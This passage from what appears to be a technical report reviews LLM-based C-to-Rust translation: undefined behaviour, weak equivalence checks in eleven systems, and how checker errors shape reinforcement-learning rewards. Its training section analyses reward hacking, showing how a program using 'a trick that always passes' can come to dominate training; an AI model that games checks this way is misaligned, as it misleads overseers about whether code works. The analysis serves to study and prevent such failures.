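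Luo and colleagues tested three small models on 515 programming problems. The table gives the share of translations whose outputs were correct.

| Model | Prompting only | After fine-tuning on example translations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 38.8% | 68.4% | 71.1% |
| CodeGemma, 7 billion parameters | 4.1% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 18.1% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

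Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 14, 19 and 6 problems respectively, and the smallest gain could easily be noise. The larger Qwen model scored 70.3% when trained with only the execution reward and 70.1% with only the reasoning score, so combining them helped very little. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, scored 96.3% without any of this training.

Luo and colleagues also tried the system on 207 functions from the Linux kernel and Huawei's products. These functions had no tests, so the researchers could report how many translations compiled and how much unsafe code they contained, but not how many behaved like the original C code.

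### What happens when x + 1 overflows

Take this C function:

```c
int next_is_larger(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

It returns 1, which means true in C, for every `int` value except the largest, which is 2,147,483,647 for the usual 32-bit `int`. Adding 1 to that value is undefined behaviour, so the C standard allows any result.

| Build | Possible result for x = 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| C without optimisation | 0, because the addition wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which is not larger than x |
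| C with optimisation | 1, because the compiler assumes that the addition never overflows and replaces the comparison with a constant |
| Rust, debug build | The program stops with an error, called a panic |
| Rust, release build with default settings | False, because Rust specifies that the addition wraps round |

Both C results are legitimate. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) explains the rule in LLVM IR, the intermediate language that the Rust compiler and the C compiler Clang both use. If an addition marked as non-wrapping overflows, its result is a special value called poison. Poison spreads through most later operations, and behaviour becomes undefined once the program needs an actual value, for example to choose a branch.

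A literal Rust translation in a release build therefore matches the unoptimised C program here but not the optimised one. A maintainer can turn a pass into a failure by changing one C compiler setting, without editing either program.

In C, overflow is undefined only for signed integers. Unsigned integers are defined to wrap around, so a Rust translation that panics when an unsigned multiplication overflows has a real bug. Hassnain found such a bug in the released translations produced by a system called FLOURINE.

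### Three ways to treat undefined behaviour

Okhravi and colleagues treat the compiled C program as the reference. If the C code, compiled with Clang on the test machine, reliably produces an output, the Rust translation should produce it too, even if the output comes from undefined behaviour. They summarise this as "C means what LLVM does". Since every test case includes instructions for building the C code, the compiler settings are also part of the reference.

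This rule gives a definite answer for every input on which the compiled program is consistent, and it favors translations that users can swap in without noticing. However, it can also require a translation to keep a security hole. If a C program reads the fifth element of a four-element array and reliably returns part of a password stored next to it, the translation must return the same part of the password. Safe Rust would panic at the invalid index, so the translator would probably need unsafe code to comply, even though TRACTOR's purpose is to eliminate such errors.

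The benchmark's automatic scoring mostly avoids this conflict. Its builders flag tests known to trigger undefined behaviour, the harness skips them, and people assess those cases separately and informally. But if nobody has noticed that a test triggers undefined behaviour, the test still requires the Rust translation to match whatever the compiled C program happened to do.

Hassnain's re-test of the published translations of eleven systems ignores inputs where the C has undefined behaviour, so any Rust result is acceptable there. Kim and colleagues state the same idea formally as refinement: a translation is correct if it can do only what the C program can do. Where the C program's behaviour is undefined, it can do anything, so any translation meets the condition. Their tool, R2C2, uses AI agents to write proofs of refinement and a proof checker to verify them. It proved 486 of 519 translations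 correct and found three that were wrong.

The refinement rule never punishes a translator for the C compiler's accidental choices. It also gives no credit for safety, because a translation that leaks the password and one that panics are both acceptable. (R2C2 can also lose track of undefined behaviour, because it compares programs after compilation. If Clang has already replaced `x + 1 > x` with 1, a Rust version that returns false looks wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore ask users to review each counterexample.)

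A third option is for the translated program to stop with an error. *&inator* (2026) describes a tool that chooses Rust types for a C program's functions and data. According to the paper, a safe translation of C code with undefined behaviour can be expected to do what the programmer intended, and probably to panic where the C would follow a null pointer or read past the end of a buffer.

The three rules give different verdicts on `next_is_larger` at the largest integer. The table covers the case where the optimised C program returns 1 and nobody has flagged the test.

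| What the translation does | Match the compiled C | Ignore undefined inputs | Require an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 1 | Accepted | Not counted | Rejected |
| Returns 0 | Rejected | Not counted | Rejected |
| Panics | Rejected | Not counted | Accepted |

Requiring an error rewards safe code most directly, but it turns a silent fault into a crash, which may be unacceptable in a program that must keep running. A translator may also add panics where the C was fine. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) gives the example of a tool that replaces C's `strcpy`, which copies text into a buffer, with Rust's `copy_from_slice`. The Rust function panics unless the source and destination have the same length, so copying a short word into a large buffer, which works in C, crashes in Rust.

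A harness can't accept every panic. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares two translations of a function that resizes a block of memory. If no memory is available, one panics and the other returns a null pointer. Running out of memory is not undefined behaviour, so here the C program determines which translation is right. A harness that requires an error only where the C is undefined must be able to detect undefined behaviour, as Hassnain's rule also requires.

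Other parts of the check may also need adjusting. A Rust program that panics normally exits with code 101, which a comparator will reject if it expects the C program's exit code. *Kani* (2026) describes a verification tool for Rust that reports any panic as a failure, including one caused by arithmetic overflow, unless the stated preconditions rule out the input. The result also depends on the build, because a default release build omits the overflow check in `next_is_larger`.

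Okhravi and colleagues think it is unclear how best to treat undefined behaviour. They consider silently changing what the program does the worst choice, worse than keeping the undefined behaviour. It seems sensible for a benchmark to compare outputs only on inputs for which the C program's behaviour is well defined, and to test separately whether the translation handles the other inputs safely. A single score for both would not show which of the two a translator does badly.

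### Filtering out undefined behaviour

No tool detects all undefined behaviour in C, so Hassnain combines several tests. A difference between the C and the Rust counts only if the C program passes all of them on that input:

1. It runs without complaint under two sanitizers, which add checks to a program while it compiles. One reports invalid memory accesses, and the other reports operations such as signed overflow. Hassnain does this with both GCC and Clang.
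2. It gives identical results at three optimisation levels, from none (`-O0`) to `-O2`.
3. It gives identical results whether the type `char` is signed or unsigned.

If any of these runs fails or times out, the input doesn't count.

The sanitizer should report the overflow when `next_is_larger` is called with the largest integer. Comparing optimisation levels can reveal other problems, such as a read of uninitialised memory, whose contents may change when the compiler arranges the program differently. Identical results are only weak evidence that the program has no such problems, because a compiler can make the same arbitrary choice at every level.

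The test with `char` covers a choice that C leaves to the compiler: whether `char` is signed. A byte with the value 200 becomes −56 if it is, so a condition such as `c > 127` can be true on one machine and false on another. Hassnain excluded a text-decoding difference in one library for this reason. The re-test keeps other choices as part of the reference. For example, it assumes 64-bit Linux and treats GCC and Clang's right shift of negative numbers as correct, because both compilers document it.

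The filter missed two cases, which Hassnain excluded by hand. One C program, from a contest for code with hidden misbehaviour, reads old data left on the stack (the memory for a function's local variables). The other calls `atoi`, a library function that converts text to an integer, on a number too large for an `int`. The C standard doesn't define the result, and the sanitizers probably missed it because they only check code compiled with them, and `atoi` is already compiled.

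There may be more such cases. Any that remain are false rejections, because the re-test rejects a translation for differing from a result that the C standard does not guarantee.

An exclusion can also hide a real fault. One translation of `uniq`, a Unix tool that removes repeated lines, crashes with a memory error. But the C version adds 0 to a null pointer on every input it reads. This is undefined in the 2017 C standard, though it's probably harmless in practice. Under Hassnain's rule, the crash therefore doesn't count, even though most users would surely call it a bug.

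Some exclusions required judgement. The re-test excludes inputs that violate a precondition stated in the original code or its documentation, as an input contract would. Hassnain added three narrower rules after seeing the cases they would exclude. One covers programs that pass a negative number to an input or output format meant for unsigned numbers. Of 180 candidate defects, the re-test excluded 12 for undefined behaviour or violated preconditions and 3 under the later rules. It also excluded 5 that were hangs, build failures or differences without a confirmed cause, which left 160.

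A language-model assistant assigned the exclusions, and Hassnain labelled 12 cases without seeing its answers. They disagreed on whether to count two. In one, the rule about unsigned formats had wrongly removed a real defect, which Hassnain restored. This suggests that a few of the other decisions could also be wrong, but the total would probably not change much.

The choice between debug and release builds mattered less than the overflow example might suggest. Hassnain took 88 cases where the Rust crashed or gave a wrong integer result and rebuilt the Rust with the other setting, and 86 still differed from the C. The remaining two were overflow panics in translations by FLOURINE, which builds its Rust with overflow checks on.

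### Whether a translation should keep the source's bugs

A C program can be wrong without any undefined behaviour. For example, a function may consistently return a length that is one too large, whichever compiler is used. A Rust version that returns the right length corrects the bug, but this makes it a less faithful translation.

In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C. Hassnain counts these as defects because the C is the reference. In one library, `buffer`, the Rust gives the correct result and the C released with it does not. These cases are false rejections if the specification requires a working program, but not if it requires preserving what the C does.

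There are good practical reasons for a Rust translation to preserve a bug in the C program. Developers often replace a large C program piece by piece, and the remaining C code may compensate for the bug. For example, if a function returns a length that is 1 too large and every caller subtracts 1, correcting the function makes every caller wrong. An automatic check also can't tell an intentional fix from a translation error, since both appear as a difference from the C.

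The argument against using the C program as the reference is that a bug can be a security hole even when its behaviour is well defined. A program that lacks a password check behaves the same way under every compiler, and a faithful translation would let the same attackers in. People usually translate C to Rust because they want safer software.

I would not want a reward to settle this, and it doesn't have to.

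A translator can keep the behaviour and report the suspected bug, which leaves the decision to the developers. A benchmark can list these differences separately, as Hassnain does, so that readers who would not count them can subtract the 12 and get 148.

Scoring by fidelity alone favours very literal translations. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several translators on 104 programming-contest problems, using expected outputs recorded from C solutions. The rule-based tool c2rust, which converts C almost line by line, scored best. It solved 100 problems, and every translation that compiled passed all its tests. But 98% of the lines it wrote were inside unsafe blocks. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* reports that c2rust's translation rules introduce undefined behaviour, which can remain when other tools refactor its output.

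### When the C contradicts the expected outputs

AdaTrans, a system by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, solved 81% of the problems on average, and only about 1% of its files contained unsafe code. Its evaluation also had two references that sometimes conflicted. While AdaTrans repairs a translation, it runs two or three example tests with known expected outputs. The final verdict comes from 10 to 200 generated tests per problem, whose expected outputs come from running the C solution.

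Hassnain ran the C solutions on the example tests and found that, for 7 of the 100 problems whose translations compiled, the C solution did not reproduce the expected outputs. A translation that matches the C solution on these problems fails the examples, so AdaTrans keeps trying to repair it. If a translation passes the examples instead, it differs from the C solution and may fail the generated tests.

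Liu, Zhao and colleagues downloaded most of the C solutions from the contest site's archive. They wrote the rest, about 30%, themselves and confirmed those by submitting them to the site's judge. The conflicts don't prove that the C is wrong in all seven cases, because an example could have been recorded incorrectly or a problem could allow several answers.

The conflicts may explain some of AdaTrans's failures. In one run, nine translations passed the examples but failed the generated tests, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the code had overfitted to the few examples. That is probably true of some, but others may have solved the problem correctly and failed because the C solution was wrong. Hassnain found defects in nine of the 100 translations (not necessarily the same nine), and three of those follow the recorded outputs instead of the C program.

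Running each C solution on its examples before translation, as TRACTOR's builders do with their tests, would have exposed all seven conflicts with almost no extra work. Someone still has to find out which of the two references is wrong in each conflict, and until then that problem should not count for or against any translator.

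## Errors that C-to-Rust equivalence checks accepted

Papers on C-to-Rust translation report success rates that depend on each system's own check of whether the Rust behaves like the C. Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use a language model to write or repair the Rust, and found little evidence of how good these checks are. In 25 of the systems, a model revises the Rust after running it on test inputs, but only six of these report results on inputs the revision loop never used. Only one of the 34 teams tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

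Eleven systems had released both the C code and their Rust translations in a form that runs as ordinary programs or libraries. Hassnain ran the two versions on the same generated inputs and compared every output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. For integer functions, the inputs included the ends of the tested range and numbers next to powers of two. Command-line programs ran with up to 3,000 combinations of options and files, including empty and binary files.

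On inputs that passed the undefined-behaviour filter, a difference counted only if the Rust code crashed or gave a wrong result. A difference in error messages alone did not count. Hassnain then traced each counted difference to its cause in the Rust code and recorded each cause as one defect, however many inputs exposed it.

The re-test found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 are wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust code follows a bug fix or a recorded output instead of the C code, and the remaining one involves shifting a negative number. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 translations, and 56 of those fail on ordinary inputs.

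| System | Translations tested | Defective | Accepted by the system's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 (no verdict on the other 13) |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | No verdict |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | No verdict |
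| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No verdict |

For 81 of the 86 errors, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the error. For three others, it ran such an input but compared only part of the result.

One of the remaining two is C2SaferRust's translation of `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, but the Rust version prints the last three lines. C2SaferRust's log records a pass, yet the released translation failed one of the system's own tests when Hassnain reran it. The paper doesn't name the other translation, but it is probably one of ACTOR's libraries, because ACTOR's release doesn't record the inputs used to check them.

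### An assertion that no execution reached

More than half of the 86 came from VERT, which compares the Rust with a reference version derived from the C. VERT compiles the C to WebAssembly, a low-level format designed for web browsers, and a tool called rWasm converts the result to Rust. *VERT* (2024) describes this reference as unreadable but "equivalent by construction". Comparing two Rust programs is easier than comparing Rust with C, but an error in either conversion would make the reference wrong.

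Two tools compare the translation with this reference. The fuzzer bolero runs both programs on many generated inputs, and the verification tool Kani checks every input within set limits.

One C function computes the hexagonal number n(2n − 1), but the generated Rust adds the first n odd numbers, which gives n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9, yet VERT's records list the translation as passing both tools.

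The Kani test asserts that the two results are equal. Kani reports a failure only if some execution can reach the assertion and violate it, so an assertion that no execution reaches always passes. Hassnain found that the assertion was unreachable in all 90 of the Kani passes that VERT recorded, 21 of which were for defective translations.

The test also runs the translation on the fixed value 12 and the reference on 0 or 1, so even a reachable assertion would have compared results for different inputs. Running both programs on the same input, 0 or 1, would not have exposed the error either, because n(2n − 1) and n² are equal for both values.

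A developer can find an unreachable assertion by replacing it with one that always fails. If the tool still reports success, the original assertion was never checking anything.

The released bolero command only replays saved inputs, and only two of VERT's 506 benchmarks include any. VERT's records don't show whether the original passes came from this command or from fuzzing, so its developers may have run a better check than the one they released. Hassnain also ran the fuzzer for 30 seconds on each of the 36 defective functions that take single integers. It reported failures for 24 of them, but only six of those failures were real differences on inputs where the C is well defined.

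Kim and colleagues ran VERT's two checks on 519 new translations, with two minutes for each check. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that Kim and colleagues' own tool, R2C2, had proved correct, and none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had passed invalid inputs to the functions, such as an array of the wrong length. In 32, it required identical outputs where refinement allows a difference, for instance when the C code has undefined behaviour and the Rust code panics. In the other 23, VERT had changed the program before checking it, for example by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones.

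VERT's checks also gave no valid counterexample for any of the three translations that R2C2 found to be wrong. One fails only on strings billions of characters long, and the other two fail only when the computer runs out of memory.

### Tests without an exposing input

In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) claim that their system, ACTOR, outperforms all previous tools. ACTOR counts a translation as correct if it passes tests hidden from the translating agent. Hiding the tests protects against code written to fit them, but the check misses any fault that none of them triggers.

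ACTOR counted 26 defective translations as correct, and 14 of them differ from the C only in how they read numbers. C's `strtol` skips spaces before a number and stops at the first character that doesn't belong to it, so it reads " 12" as 12 and "3.14" as 3. Rust's standard function for reading an integer returns an error for both. Another nine of the 26 crash if the input is missing a word or contains bytes that aren't valid UTF-8.

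Human programmers miss similar cases. In the user study *Translating C To Rust* (2024), participants translated C programs and reported that their Rust versions passed their own tests. When the researchers fuzzed the translations, an average of 68% of the tests showed a discrepancy. The tests that every translation failed often involved unusual uses of C library functions. The researchers add that some of the differences may not matter in practice. The same is probably true of a program that rejects the input " 12".

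In His2Trans's Rust translation of the library `buffer`, the call `buffer_append_n("hello", 1)` appends the whole word instead of one character because the function ignores the length. His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own instead of the project's tests, and none of the 14 calls this function. The project's test for it fails on the released Rust.

Running more tests doesn't help if they all leave out the same kind of input. Syzygy's paper reports that its translation of the compressor Zopfli passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. Given an empty input, the C still writes a final block of data, but the Rust writes nothing. (Syzygy's release contains no verdict, so this translation is not among the 86.)

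### Comparing only part of the result

*SACTOR* (2025) relies on end-to-end tests, which run the whole program, and rejects fuzzing and symbolic execution (working out a program's results for whole classes of inputs at once) as impractical for real programs. In the translation of the program Holdem-Odds, one Rust function returns true for every card. SACTOR's test detects this error and prints a failure message, but then exits with code 0, which normally means success. The check reads only the exit code, so it accepts the translation.

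C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the start of a file, can drop the last part of what it reads. It loses 4,095 bytes of the file used in one of C2SaferRust's own acceptance tests. That test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux device that rejects all data as if the disk were full, so the check compares only the exit status and error message and can't detect the missing bytes.

RustMap's translation of the compressor `bzip2` puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file it writes. The ordinary `bzip2` decompressor rejects these files, including those made from RustMap's own test inputs. But RustMap's check first passes them through `bzip2recover`, a tool that rescues data from damaged files, and then decompresses the result. This repairs the fault before the comparison, like a normalisation that is much too loose. The translation also corrupts every byte of 128 or above,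 encodes runs of identical bytes wrongly and crashes on one-byte inputs.

A check can also discard part of a program's behaviour before the comparison. When RustAssure checks a single function, it replaces calls through function pointers with stubs, so it can't compare the values the function passes back to its caller through those calls. The C library `libcsv`, in one of its settings, distinguishes an empty field, as in `a,,b`, from a quoted empty string, as in `a,"",b`. The Rust translation passes the same value for both, and the stubs would hide the difference. RustAssure recorded no verdict on this function, so it isn't one of the three partial comparisons.

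### When the checks compared everything

FLOURINE's fuzzer rejected all six of its defective translations. One of them was supposed to pack four bytes into a single number. The C code shifts the bytes by 0, 8, 16 and 24 bits and combines them, so the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46 give 775,475,992. The Rust code shifts each byte as an 8-bit value, using a function that takes the shift distance modulo 8. All four distances become 0, so the bytes don't move, and the program adds them and returns 337.

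FLOURINE nevertheless released this file as a success. In each of the six cases, the log shows that the fuzzer rejected the model's first attempt, and the release contains that attempt instead of the later one that passed. The same mix-up affects 20 of the 286 files that Hassnain tested, so a published success rate can be correct even if the code released with it is wrong.

ACTOR's tests give similar evidence. When Hassnain replayed 1,129 of its recorded inputs, defects appeared only in translations ACTOR had already rejected. This supports ACTOR's comparator but doesn't measure how often the inputs miss a fault, and the re-test found many that they missed. Across all eleven systems, 121 of the 160 defects appear only on inputs that the system's own check never ran. Hassnain sometimes ran far more cases than the system's check had, as with C2SaferRust's four programs, where he ran 8,574 and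 the check had run 47.

### How reliable the counts are

To measure how well the re-test finds errors, Hassnain planted faults in translations that agreed with the C, usually by changing an operator or adjusting a constant by one. The share caught ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans, with at least 42% for ACTOR and 88% for FLOURINE's functions on single integers.

The true number of defects is therefore probably well above 160, especially in the larger programs. Of 935 planted faults that the C2SaferRust test missed and that Hassnain couldn't show to be harmless, 619 were in code the test never ran. Dividing the number of defects found by the share of planted faults caught would not estimate the total well, because a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to find than a changed operator.

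The labels are less certain than the defects themselves. The language-model assistant that assigned the exclusions also grouped the differences into defects and classified them. Hassnain independently labelled a sample of nine defects and agreed with the assistant on the cause of all nine and the class of eight. One disagreement in nine is compatible with a true disagreement rate from below 1% to nearly 50%, so the split between 93 defects on ordinary inputs and 54 on unusual ones is approximate. But every counted defect has an input that reproduces it, and Hassnain confirmed each one in the Rust code. The paper reports no responses from the developers of the eleven systems, who might have explained some of the missing records.

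The re-test is better evidence about the checks than about current models' abilities. VERT's paper used models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and 48 of the 305 functions tested from its release were defective. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to translate VERT's benchmark programs, and R2C2 found only three of the 519 translations wrong. A weak check lets fewer errors through when nearly all translations are right. Weak checks matter more on larger programs, where models still make more mistakes and nobody can prove the result correct.

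### Testing a check with planted faults

Heimdall is the only surveyed system whose developers tested their check on programs known to be wrong. It translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel for jobs such as filtering network packets. Hassnain couldn't re-test its translations because they don't run as ordinary programs.

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra et al., 2026) compiles the C and the Rust to the same low-level bytecode and converts each program into formulas that describe its outputs. A solver then searches for an input on which the outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, Heimdall marks the translation as verified.

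To test this check, Dasu and colleagues altered a single field in a program's bytecode. They ran the altered program in an interpreter to confirm that its behaviour had changed, because a good check should accept harmless alterations. The check caught all 119 alterations that changed behaviour. If it missed 2.5% of such faults, it would have had only about a 5% chance of catching all 119. It also accepted all 359 comparisons of a program with itself, which shows that it doesn't simply reject everything.

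A separate test of the conversion into formulas compared the formulas for 43 kinds of instruction with the interpreter's results, using 200 random inputs for each kind. The test exposed a bug in the interpreter, which was serving as the reference.

Heimdall verified 109 of 115 translations as equivalent, assuming that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros. By design, the check accepts Rust that properly handles a failed call the C ignores. It could also accept Rust that handles a failed call badly, because the default check doesn't cover failures.

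The formulas also don't distinguish an atomic memory update, which other threads can't interrupt, from an ordinary one. Heimdall compensates by counting the atomic instructions in both programs, but Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a coarse test. A translation with the right number of atomic instructions in the wrong places could pass.

Weaker checks accept far more errors. Dasu and colleagues also asked four coding agents to translate 51 of the programs without Heimdall and to keep working until they believed the Rust was equivalent. All 204 translations compiled, but only 35 passed the equivalence check. Some failures may reflect harmless differences, such as storing a value in a different kind of kernel data structure.

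In another experiment, the planted faults were in the C reference. Heimdall flagged 13 of 16 faulty C programs and none of 18 correct ones. In the three cases it missed, the Rust produced the same visible output as the faulty C. One of these C programs sends a 32-byte record, although only the first 16 bytes should be public and the rest contain kernel addresses. The agent's translation sends the same 32 bytes, so the check correctly accepted it as equivalent even though it leaks the addresses.

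### Searching for inputs that expose differences

Developers can test the translation instead of the check by having an agent look for inputs that make the translation fail. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a system that does this, called ACToR (unrelated to ACTOR). One agent translates the C program into Rust that passes 15 initial tests. A second agent reads both programs, builds a fuzzer suited to them and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It adds three such inputs to the tests, and the first agent revises the Rust to pass them. By default, the agents do this search and revision ten times.

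Li and colleagues measured the effect on six C utilities with at least 60 hidden tests each. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests passed rose from 89.2% for the first translation to 98.2% after ten rounds. The result varied a little between runs of the whole process, averaging 97.0% over three. The stronger model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.7% without the search. Translating the six programs cost $201 in total and took about two and a half hours per program.

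Li and colleagues also ran ACToR on C2SaferRust's translations of seven programs, and its search raised the share of hidden tests they passed from 76.3% to 92.9%. In the re-test, Hassnain found defects in three of the four C2SaferRust programs. Both results suggest that C2SaferRust's original check was too weak.

Li and colleagues also compared ACToR with a version whose second agent writes tests to run as many lines of the C program as possible, without looking for differences between the C and Rust programs. They had each version translate 57 utilities, then ran its translations on the other version's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the other version's tests, while the other version's translations passed only 58.4% of ACToR's.

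This 36.7-point gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because the two percentages come from different tests. ACToR keeps a test only if one of its earlier translations failed it, which makes its tests unusually hard. Still, the result is good evidence that a test suite can run most of a program's lines and miss many differences, because a line that reads a number runs whether the input is "12" or " 12".

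ACToR adds a test only if the C program runs successfully on it, which doesn't rule out undefined behaviour. An agent looking for disagreements may well find inputs that trigger it, so filtering the new tests as Hassnain did would help.

Li and colleagues didn't test the second agent's search on planted faults, so it is also unclear how many differences the agent misses. They do report results on inputs that the revision loop never used, which Heimdall's developers don't. None of the 34 teams in Hassnain's survey both tested on planted faults and reported results on inputs kept out of revision.

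## What comparison errors do to training

The harm that wrong verdicts do to a model in training depends partly on how often the check is wrong and partly on whether its errors correlate with anything the model can control.

### The reward the model receives

Suppose a share p of the model's programs for a task is correct. The check accepts a correct program with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α, so β is the false rejection rate and α is the false acceptance rate. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, correct programs contribute p(1 − β) to the mean reward and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)α. Adding the two gives

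mean reward = α + (1 − α − β)p.

A perfect check would give a mean reward of p. With errors, the mean reward is α + Jp, where J = 1 − α − β is Youden's index. J is also the gap between the expected reward of a correct program, 1 − β, and that of a wrong one, α. Zheng and colleagues measured an α of 13.5% and a β of 3.7% for GPT-5.2's checkers, so J is about 0.83.

The constant does little harm because training usually compares each program's reward with the average for the same task. A correct program's expected reward is J(1 − p) above that average, and a wrong program's is Jp below it. Both differences are J times what a perfect check would give, so these errors weaken the signal without changing its direction, as long as J is positive.

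Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relationship and state its assumption that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct. A test that fails occasionally because of thread timing may approximately satisfy this assumption. Most of the faults in earlier sections do not, because a faulty reference or comparator misjudges the same kinds of program every time.

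Programs can be sorted into kinds, where kind k makes up a share wₖ of the attempts and passes with probability aₖ. The mean reward is Σwₖaₖ. Training favours every kind whose aₖ is above this mean, whether or not its programs are correct.

Suppose 20% of the programs for a task are correct but pass only 70% of the time, 1% use a trick that always passes, and the other 79% are wrong and always fail. Then α is 1.25%, β is 30% and J is about 0.69, which looks good. The mean reward is 0.15, so the correct programs and the trick both become more common at first. Once the failing programs are gone, the mean is above 0.7, so correct programs score below average and training shifts towards the trick, unless the trick was so rare that the model stopped producing it first. Every remaining wrong program then uses the trick, so α is 100% and J has fallen to −0.3, a drop that could not be predicted from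 the error rates measured before training.

### A group of eight programs

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of programs for one task. It calculates each program's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the program's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of writing that program.

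Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task with several valid answers, and six are correct. One of the six prints the recorded answer, and the other five print a different valid answer. Exact matching rejects those five along with the two wrong programs, so the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. A correct checker would accept all six, for a mean of 3/4 and a standard deviation of about 0.43.

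| Programs | Advantage with exact matching | Advantage with a right checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, prints the recorded answer | +2.65 | +0.58 |
| 5 correct, print another valid answer | −0.38 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | −0.38 | −1.73 |

With exact matching, the correct programs still have a higher average advantage (+0.13) than the wrong ones (−0.38), as the formula predicts for a positive J. But five correct programs get the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, and the wrong ones are penalized too lightly.

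What the model learns from these rejections depends on whether the recorded answers follow a pattern. If the reference for a route-finding task always prefers lower-numbered points, the model can learn to do the same. It would still solve the task, but with less variety than the task allows. If the recorded answer is an arbitrary choice among the valid ones, the model can't predict it, and the rejections act more like random noise. If all six correct programs had printed answers that differed from the recorded one, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

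Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for a check whose error rates are known. One replaces each reward r with (r − α)/(1 − α − β), which has the right average. This has no effect if it is applied before GRPO standardises the rewards, because subtracting a constant from every reward, or dividing every reward by one, doesn't change the standardised values. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update.

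Their other correction needs only β. It gives each accepted program a weight of β and each rejected one a weight of β − 1. In the example β is 5/6, so the accepted program gets +0.83 and the other seven get −0.17 each. The weights of the six correct programs add up to zero, so the net push is only against the wrong ones. But each of the five rejected correct programs is still pushed down as hard as each wrong one, because error rates alone can't be used to tell which rejected programs were correct.

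Cai and colleagues report that both corrections brought training on maths problems close to the results of an error-free reward and still helped when the errors were not purely random. To estimate β during training, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. For code with several valid outputs, writing a checker would make more sense because it fixes the individual verdicts.

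### Training with better checkers and tests

Zheng and colleagues tested how checkers affect training by using GRPO, with a group size of eight, to train Qwen3-8B on Python problems. They trained the model once with exact matching and once with generated checkers for the problems that need them. One training set was the filtered collection of 26,000 problems described earlier, and the other was the 1,200 of those problems whose reference solutions pass only with a checker. The scores are the share of problems solved on the first attempt in two parts of LiveCodeBench.

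| Training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 affected problems, exact matching | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 affected problems, checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 mixed problems, exact matching | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 mixed problems, checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

On the affected problems, checkers added 5.9 points on v5 and 4.4 on v6, but on the mixed set they added only 1.0 and 1.9. The smaller gains are roughly what one would expect, because exact matching works for about nine in ten of the mixed problems.

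Zheng and colleagues report one result for each setting and mention no repeated training runs, so the reader can't tell how much the scores would vary with a different random seed. They tested each model four times on each of the 279 problems in v5. Chance in those 1,116 attempts alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.5 points, which could explain the 1.0-point gain but not the 5.9-point gain. The 1.9-point gain on v6, which they call disproportionate, amounts to about three of 170 problems.

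The larger gain could have two causes. Exact matching may have pushed the model away from correct programs, as in the group of eight, or it may have rejected whole groups and left the model with little to learn from. The second seems likely to matter a lot on problems chosen because their own reference solution fails. It would also explain why the model trained with exact matching still improved by 2.2 points on v5, though that improvement may also be chance. The amount of usable training data mattered more than the checkers, since the model trained on 26,000 problems with exact matching beat the one trained on 1,200 problems with checkers.

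Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for CodeContests+. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with either the original CodeContests tests or the CodeContests+ tests. A program received +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. They scored the resulting models on LiveCodeBench, averaging 15 attempts per problem.

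| Difficulty | Original tests | CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The gains are all in the expected direction but small, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs either. The comparison can't isolate the effect of checkers, because the tests changed at the same time. Only 67.1% of the generated inputs in the original collection met the constraints of their problems, and the new version replaced all of them. Wang and colleagues also trained on problems for which the new tests had accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones, a choice that favours the new tests.

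### Partial credit

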